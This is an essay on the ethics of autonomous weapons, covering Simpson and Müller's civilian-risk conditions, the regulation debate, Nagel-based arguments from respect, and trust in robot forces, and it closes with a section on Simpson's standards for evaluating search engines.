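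Müller thinks the danger of more wars is temporary. He grants that a country with autonomous weapons will lose fewer soldiers, win public support for war more easily, and be able to keep a small war going for longer. But he says this is true of every new weapon that acts at a distance, and that the risk of war drops again once the other side has it too. It is not obvious that the risk would drop in the case of autonomous weapons. When both sides fight with rifles, both have soldiers to lose, but if both send machines, each can start a war without putting many of its own people in danger, at least at first.

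Properly read, the first condition already covers extra attacks, because r2 is the risk from everything the force does. But a licensing body would find it far easier to test a weapon's error rate per attack than this total risk, and the rule that Simpson and Müller proposed to governments is about that error rate.

### What autonomy adds to remote control

Their 2014 policy memo turned the argument into five recommendations.

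1. Set up an international agency to write technical standards for autonomous weapons.
2. Set up national bodies to apply those standards, license weapons and control manufacturers.
3. Extend war crimes law to people who distribute weapons that fall short, or who use any autonomous weapon maliciously or negligently.
4. Allow distribution only of weapons that perform better than humans, so that civilians face less risk than when people pursue the same targets.
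5. Allow the weapons to kill only when there is a compelling military reason.

The third would put manufacturers on trial as well as soldiers. The fourth compares how well humans and machines perform the same task, so a weapon could pass it and still kill more civilians by making more attacks.

Simpson and Müller included the fifth because a country that wants to spare its soldiers can already use remotely operated weapons, which save just as many soldiers. The memo assumes these weapons obey the laws of war as well as other human-controlled weapons do. Autonomy adds uncertainty, so an army needs a reason to accept it. Simpson and Müller give three: the speed of combat, unreliable links to the operator, and numbers, since people cannot control every machine in a large swarm. Sparrow also expected the first two to push armies towards autonomy.

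These are all reasons why autonomy helps an army win, not why it makes civilians safer. Autonomous weapons are usually compared with infantry, but if a remotely operated drone could do the job, it is also a feasible technology. The second condition then seems to require that an autonomous weapon be at least as safe for civilians as the drone. Simpson and Müller apply their first condition to drones too, but they do not draw this further conclusion. On this reading, speed or numbers could not justify replacing a drone with a machine that is more dangerous to civilians.

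The case for autonomy is stronger where remote control is impossible, as it may be underwater or under heavy jamming. The alternatives are then a crewed weapon or no attack. But if the army would otherwise have called off the attack, using an autonomous weapon does not lower anyone's risk.

### Tanks, tractors and eastern Ukraine

Simpson and Müller thought some weapons would meet their conditions. The conditions are easiest to meet where there are few civilians, such as in the deep sea, space, empty desert and the sky during air-to-air combat. In 2015 they also predicted that within the coming decade machines would accurately distinguish armoured vehicles and artillery from soft-skinned vehicles, because armour and artillery tend to have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. Such machines could patrol the border of eastern Ukraine and stop Russian armour from crossing. In Syria, they could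 look for the pickup trucks with mounted machine guns that Islamic State favoured. Simpson and Müller expected the enemy to respond with camouflage and human shields, but did not think this would defeat the weapons.

The decade is now over, and the war in Ukraine has grown far beyond the one they had in mind. Drones there carry software that recognises vehicles, but by 2025 a human pilot commonly chose the target and the software followed it if jamming cut the link. This shows that a machine can stay locked on to a tank, but it is weak evidence about how often a machine choosing its own targets would pick the wrong vehicle. The targets have also changed, and by 2025 Russian assault troops often rode motorcycles or drove civilian cars. A weapon that attacks only armour might be very safe for civilians, but it would not attack those troops, and widening the list of targets to include them would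 remove much of that safety.

Besides recognising a tank, an autonomous weapon has to understand what is happening around the tank. In 2023, legal and software experts told the Lords committee that AI could not make sense of the context of a battle and probably never would, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*. That prediction looks rash after three years of rapid progress, but a weapon can still identify a tank correctly and not notice a family sheltering behind it.

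We could not work out r2 from a test of how well a machine recognises vehicles, even if it scored perfectly. Simpson and Müller give no figures for r1 or r2. They call it a "deep and difficult question" which of the two is likely to be greater, and note that Arkin expects the machines to do better while the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects them to do worse. To measure either number, we would have to compare similar operations with and without the weapons, count the civilians killed, and know whether the army would have attacked at all without the machines. We would also have to separate the machines' contribution from everyone else's. At a panel reported by UNA-UK, Noah Sylvia of the defence think tank RUSI similarly described autonomous systems as parts of an integrated force. If a human analyst supplies the wrong coordinates and a machine carries out the attack, any civilian deaths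 count towards r2, but a test of the machine would not predict them.

So the claim that autonomous weapons are fair to civilians if r2 is low enough is better supported than the forecast that some of these weapons will meet that condition. The forecast is most plausible for submarine warfare and least plausible for fighting in towns.

### Regulate, don't ban

Simpson and Müller wanted governments to have the basic rules in place by 2020. Governments missed that deadline, and in November 2026 United Nations talks in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers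 weakened the final agreement, which leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

This partly supports Simpson's doubts about a ban. In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, he responded to an open letter in which AI researchers called for one. He said a country may be right to give up these weapons only if its rivals and enemies will do the same. He thought that was conceivable for advanced systems, which few countries can build and which need visible factories and test sites, but hopeless for weapons people can make in a basement. Baroness Helic made a similar point in the Lords in June 2026, calling autonomous weapons cheap, scalable and hard to contain, as UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns* (2026) reports.

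Simpson also concedes in that reply that the world would be better if offensive autonomous weapons never existed. This is in tension with the 2014 memo, in which he and Müller compared failing to develop autonomous weapons to sending infantry out without helmets. If the weapons make war safer for both soldiers and civilians, it is hard to see why the world would be better without them. Perhaps he was thinking of warlords and terrorists, who would ignore licensing rules.

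But the same countries stand in the way of both a ban and binding international regulation. By 2024 Simpson seems to have lowered his hopes. In *Lessons in AI Policy*, a report of a lecture Simpson gave that February, Hinga (2024) says he argued that treaty bans are unlikely because compliance is hard to verify, so individual governments must make sure the risks are fairly shared.

In their 2014 memo, Simpson and Müller explain why this is a poor substitute. A country at war gains when its weapons protect its own soldiers, but it can win just as well with weapons that kill foreign civilians. Everyone would like all armies to use safe weapons, but each army has little selfish reason to do so. Under national regulation, a country's civilians would have to rely on the enemy's regulator to protect them. Simpson and Müller therefore wanted war crimes law to enforce the standards, with the International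 Criminal Court as a backstop.

UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, a summary of the Lords committee's 2023 inquiry, criticised Britain for having no operational definition of an autonomous weapon. The Ministry of Defence had told the committee that a narrow definition could soon go out of date. That worry is reasonable, but a licensing body needs a definition to know which weapons require a licence. A government could apply the two conditions to its own arsenal without waiting for an agreement in Geneva. It would keep an autonomous weapon out of service until tests showed that the weapon was safer for civilians than the alternatives, including the remotely operated weapons the government already has.

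## Respect and trust between people and machines

An autonomous weapon could meet both of Simpson and Müller's conditions and still seem an indecent way to kill someone. People who feel this are not mainly worried about how many civilians die, and many would make the same complaint on behalf of soldiers. Lowering r2 does not answer their objection, because r1 and r2 measure only the risk to civilians.

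Simpson and Müller consider two versions of the complaint, one of which is about horror. People might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human to a lower risk of being killed by a machine, just as some would rather pay more for a product than pay less and have part of the price go in tax. They borrow the writer Barbara Ehrenreich's speculation that the culture of war grew out of a prehistoric fear of being eaten, which a robot hunting people might revive. They concede that a strong and widespread aversion could justify giving up the weapons or allowing them no mistakes. But they expect the aversion to fade, as shoppers' reluctance to use self-checkout tills did.

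In the other version, the concern is that moral agents owe one another respect, even in war. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* distinguishes this from the claim that death by robot is more horrible than death by human hand.

### Nagel's principle

This idea comes from *War and Massacre*, which the American philosopher Thomas Nagel published in 1972, during the Vietnam War. Nagel wanted to explain why some ways of fighting are wrong no matter how much good they would do. He argued that anything we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject". It must express an attitude towards him in particular, and he must be able to recognise himself as its object.

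Killing can meet this standard. A soldier who fires a machine gun at a man throwing grenades at him is responding to what that man is doing. If he instead shoots the man's wife and children to distract him, he is merely using them. Nagel says such violence takes on the character of a "purely bureaucratic operation".

He also suggests asking what the attacker could say to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet could say, "It's either you or me." But an attacker could not tell the people of Hiroshima that he had to burn them to give their government a reason to surrender. He might offer that justification to the world at large, but it has nothing to do with anything the victims had done.

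Nagel mostly uses the principle to decide whom soldiers may attack, but he applies it to weapons too. He condemns napalm and expanding bullets because they do far more to a body than stopping a soldier requires. This does not rule out autonomous weapons, since a machine can fire the same bullet as an infantryman. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, applies the principle not only to what a weapon does to the body but also to how the decision to kill reaches the victim. Simpson and Müller accept that if autonomous weapons fail this test, armies should not use them, however reliable they become.

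Nagel's question about what we could say to the victim also bears on the argument from lower risk. An army could tell a civilian that its soldiers would have put her in more danger than its machines do, and Simpson and Müller see no reason for her to refuse the machines. Sparrow replies that her consent would be coerced, because the same army is making both threats. But her preference may still matter even if her consent is coerced, just as a kidnapper ought to loosen a hostage's ropes when she asks, although she has not consented to the kidnapping.

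### Is the robot the killer or the weapon?

Sparrow grants in this paper that machines attacking tanks, ships or aircraft in a restricted area might distinguish military targets from civilian ones more reliably than people do. He therefore needs an objection that applies even to accurate weapons, and the one he gives concerns who does the killing.

If the robot is the killer, then no person has decided that this particular enemy should die, and the relationship Nagel requires is missing. But Sparrow admits that it is odd to call something a killer when it is not a moral agent. We could equally say that the officer kills and the robot is her weapon. The relationship is then between her and her victims, even though she doesn't know who they are. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away seldom knows who will die, and someone who lays a landmine cannot know who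 will step on it. Many people are uneasy about these weapons too, but military ethicists have not rejected every weapon that kills strangers from a distance.

Sparrow falls back on an appeal to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes him no suffering. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, but once a society agrees on what does, soldiers have to respect that. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He takes this to mean that most people think sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. If so, an officer who does it expresses contempt whether or not she feels any. Sparrow concludes that the case for calling these weapons "evil in themselves" is weaker than many critics suppose, but strong enough to support a treaty banning them.

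The survey offers only limited support for this argument, since people may have been hostile because they expected robots to malfunction, which is a worry about risk rather than respect. Some philosophers also reply that deferring to public attitudes is a weak form of respect. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, they say, respect for those civilians is a reason to send it. This reply is persuasive where civilians are in danger, but less so for enemy soldiers, whom the army is trying to kill either way.

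### Does getting used to a practice make it acceptable?

Simpson and Müller also accept that what counts as disrespectful depends partly on convention, but they use the point to defend the weapons. They cite Nagel's own remark that a punch in the mouth is an insult, not just an injury, because of the culture we live in. Artillery, which kills large numbers of people who never see their attacker, might once have seemed disrespectful, but today only someone nostalgic for medieval chivalry would object to it on that ground. Simpson and Müller expect that as robots become common in ordinary life, handing a task to one will no longer seem disrespectful.

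The history of artillery shows that revulsion at a weapon can fade, but it does not show that the revulsion was a mistake. Familiarity sometimes changes what an act means. Using a stranger's first name was once rude in Britain and now usually isn't, and the change wrongs nobody. But people can also get used to something that is still wrong. Nagel complained that everyone knew how painful and disfiguring burns are, yet American weapons policy took no account of it. Sparrow points out that opinion can also turn against a weapon, as it did with chemical weapons, which were once widely accepted and are now prohibited.

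Nagel's principle is about what the *victim* can recognise, so one way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the people the machines act on have changed their minds. Shoppers got used to self-checkout by using it themselves, but an army will get used to its robots long before the people they hunt do.

If convention makes killing by robot disrespectful now, the first victims suffer that disrespect even if later generations would not. Simpson and Müller could answer that civilian robots will change the convention before armies rely on the change, but that is a reason to wait until it has changed. They also admit that nobody can know whether these weapons will follow the usual pattern, because armies may use them in too few places for people to grow familiar with them.

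Sparrow's position has a matching weakness. He says that if the campaign for a ban succeeds, people will think it recognised something that was true all along. But if the weapons are disrespectful only because people see them that way, a ban would help to preserve the attitude that justifies it. His argument supports a ban for as long as the revulsion lasts, but gives no reason to preserve that revulsion.

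### Why an army of robots might lose

Before he worked with Müller, Simpson had reached a much less favourable conclusion about robots at war. In *Robots, Trust and War* (2011), he argued that an army made up wholly or mainly of autonomous robots could not win a counter-insurgency, a war against fighters who hide among civilians. Success in such a war depends on winning over the population, and Simpson thought civilians would have no good reason to trust the robots or the government that sent them.

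His argument rests on a distinction between trusting people and merely predicting what they will do. A burglar may rely on a householder to leave for work at eight, but he doesn't trust her to. For Simpson, trusting someone means relying on her to take you into account when she acts. She knows that you are relying on her and responds to it, and if she lets you down, you feel betrayed. A villager who tells a patrol where insurgents have buried a bomb relies on the soldiers to keep his name secret, and to protect him if it gets out.

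People can be trustworthy for various reasons, including self-interest, affection and a sense of obligation. Simpson thinks the most important reason is good character, by which he means at least a settled tendency to value certain things and the competence to act sensibly on those values. Good character is especially useful when nobody can say in advance what will need doing. The villager can't list everything the soldiers should do to keep him safe, so he needs them to care whether he is safe.

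Simpson argued that robots lack the motives this requires. They follow rules, and rules produce perverse results in unforeseen situations. This describes the robots of 2011 better than today's, which learn much of their behaviour from data, but a machine can learn without caring about anyone. If engineers did build a robot that acted from good motives, people could befriend it and hold it responsible for what it did. Sending it to war would then be morally no better than sending a person, as Sparrow had argued about a robot that could be punished.

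The other half of the argument concerns the government. When it sends soldiers, it risks something it values, which gives civilians evidence that it means to see the war through. Robots are expendable. A government that has lost only machines can easily withdraw, and the villagers who helped it will still be there when the insurgents come back. Robots appeal to politicians because they avoid this risk, but that also makes the robots hard to trust. Simpson welcomed this conclusion because he thought that having something to lose helps to keep war a last resort.

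### Would the villager trust the soldiers either?

Carol Lord replied to Simpson in 2019. She accepted for the sake of argument that winning over civilians matters in these wars, though she noted that the evidence for it is thin. Her main objection is that Simpson asks more of robots than civilians could ask of soldiers.

Soldiers serve under rules and supervision, and face punishment if they misbehave, so a villager who sees a soldier behaving well can't tell whether he is decent or afraid of a court martial. In a 2013 article on trustworthiness, Simpson suggested that people can rely on the judgment of others or on the institutions someone belongs to, and that they may assume a stranger is decent when most people are and little depends on it. Lord answers that the villager would need grounds to trust the institutions too, and that in a war the villager's life may depend on whether the soldier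 is decent.

Foreign soldiers may also have values very different from the villager's, which creates a dilemma for Simpson. If good character means only valuing some things consistently and acting sensibly on them, a well-programmed robot might have it. If it means sharing the villager's values, many foreign soldiers lack it too. Even soldiers of good character would not always do what civilians want. A villager may want insurgents shot on sight, while a conscientious soldier might try to capture them.

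Lord thinks people more often trust someone to fill a role. She trusts her regular mechanic to fix her car, whatever his motives, because he is competent and has taken on the job. Her trust is more than a prediction, since she would feel let down if he did the job badly. A robot could perhaps earn similar trust within a limited role. It might need some capacity for loyalty, but not the full moral understanding that would make losing it as serious as losing a soldier.

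This shows that Simpson was too quick to infer a lack of trust from a lack of good character. But the mechanic knows his customer is depending on him, and he can choose to do right by her. If a robot can do neither, the villager seems to be trusting the army behind it, as a customer trusts a garage rather than its tools. Lord herself says that civilians may judge the force as a whole more than its individual members. It then matters whether that army will stay, which is the other half of Simpson's argument.

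Lord goes further and suggests that people may trust machines whatever the machines are like. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot that mostly rephrased what they typed, believed it understood them, and its creator's secretary confided in it. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners have developed feelings for them. These cases show that people can respond to machines in this way, but Simpson was asking when trust is rational, and Lord leaves open whether trust of this kind would be. A villager who risks his life by trusting a machine also has more reason to be careful than the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner.

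Her reply about commitment is stronger. A government that loses no soldiers faces less pressure at home to withdraw, so sending robots might signal that it can stay for years. If the robots protect civilians better than soldiers do, holding them back might look like indifference. How people read the signal would depend on their past dealings with the government and their experience of robots, among other things. Recent history supports her doubts about Simpson's version. American soldiers died in Afghanistan for two decades, and the United States still left in 2021.

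Soldiers may find autonomous weapons hard to trust as well. Danks and Roff (2014), in *How to Not Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, argue that, at least in the near future, soldiers will trust a weapon less as it becomes more autonomous, because they cannot predict what it will do or understand why. They suggest giving it a specialist handler, as armies do with dogs, and having it train with the whole unit or go on low-stakes missions first, though civilians in a war zone would not have these chances to get used to it.

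### Can both papers be right?

The 2011 paper is about whether robot armies can win a certain kind of war, and the 2016 paper is about whether killings by autonomous weapons can be just. A weapon can be fair to civilians and still fail to win them over, and Schulzke (2011) defends both ideas in *Robots as weapons in just wars*. He argues that robots can fight justly if their programmers make them fire only at the most clearly hostile targets. But he advises against using them for counter-insurgency, because they may alienate the local people and escalate the conflict.

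In 2011 Simpson was discussing armies with few or no people in them. In the 2016 paper, he and Müller expect autonomous weapons to be useful against irregular forces such as Islamic State, but they have in mind machines that destroy gun trucks in a defined area as part of a larger force. That passage therefore need not conflict with what Simpson had said earlier.

The two questions are connected in one respect, because just war theory traditionally requires a state to have a reasonable chance of success before it goes to war. If Simpson was right in 2011, a government that fought an insurgency with robots alone might not meet this requirement, even if every robot satisfied the two conditions on risk.

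Simpson and Müller expect familiarity to remove disrespect, but it would probably not remove distrust. Although convention can change what an act expresses, it can't give a machine a motive. After years of living beside robots, the villager might predict their behaviour very well and still have no reason to think they take him into account. If Lord is right about roles, familiarity would help more, because it would teach people what to expect of a robot and what they were entitled to demand, though they could also learn that robots leave as soon as the war becomes unpopular.

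Explanations might do more than familiarity to build trust. Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, say that if people can't work out how a machine reaches its decisions and what justifies them, the machine will have to explain this to them. An explanation might help someone who already believes that the machine reports its reasons honestly, but the villager would need a reason to believe that too.

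### Trust in search engines

Simpson came to robots from a wider interest in trust and technology. His doctoral thesis was called "Trust on the Internet", and Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge funded both the 2011 paper and his work on search engines. In "Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool" (2012), he examines how well a search engine serves someone who wants knowledge. A 2012 piece of the same title from the Institute of Network Cultures discusses the article in detail.

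Simpson calls a search engine a "surrogate expert". Someone who knows little about a subject might ask a knowledgeable friend whom to consult, and a search engine similarly points to people and pages likely to have the answer. Engineers already judged search engines by precision, the share of results that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant pages that the engine finds. If eight of ten results are relevant, and the web holds eighty relevant pages, precision is 80% and recall is 10%.

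Simpson adds three standards. *Timeliness* is how quickly the user reaches a relevant result, so an engine does best when the first link is relevant. *Authority prioritisation* means ranking credible sources above unreliable ones. *Objectivity* requires the order of the results to reflect a defensible judgment of their relative relevance. He imagines a search for important philosophers that lists all the Germans first and all the French last, although neither group is more important. Every name belongs on the list, but anyone who stops reading early will get a false picture of philosophy.

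Simpson's main worry about search engines was personalisation, the adjusting of results to suit each user. People already tend to favour information that confirms what they believe. A search engine that learns from the links they open may show them even more of that information, and they won't see what it has moved down the list. Simpson thought only "epistemic saints", who look for opposing views every time they search, would be immune. He advised people making serious enquiries to turn personalisation off or use a search engine without it. He also thought that objectivity is a public good, which gives governments at least an initial reason to regulate search companies.

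In a talk the year before, *Google, Crowds and Mobs*, Simpson (2011) had made a related complaint about ranking search results by what earlier users did. He said this increasingly led people to follow "foolish mobs" rather than a wise crowd. Such ranking still worked well for many everyday searches, but less well for specialised ones, such as those academics often make.

As the Institute of Network Cultures points out, some personalisation is plainly useful. Someone who searches for a restaurant wants one nearby, and a friend giving advice would assume the same. The piece suggests that search engines should state the assumptions they make about a user, so that the user can correct them. It also argues that objectivity adds nothing to the other standards, because a slanted list must either leave out relevant pages or rank them badly for authority. Simpson's list of philosophers is a counterexample,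 because it could include everyone and link only to excellent sources but still be slanted.

*Answering machines*, a later philosophical paper, argues that a search engine can give people exactly what they want and still be a bad one, because some standards of knowledge apply to search engines whether or not their users are satisfied. Simpson's worry about personalisation depends on something like this being true, since a user whose results always match his own views may have no complaints.
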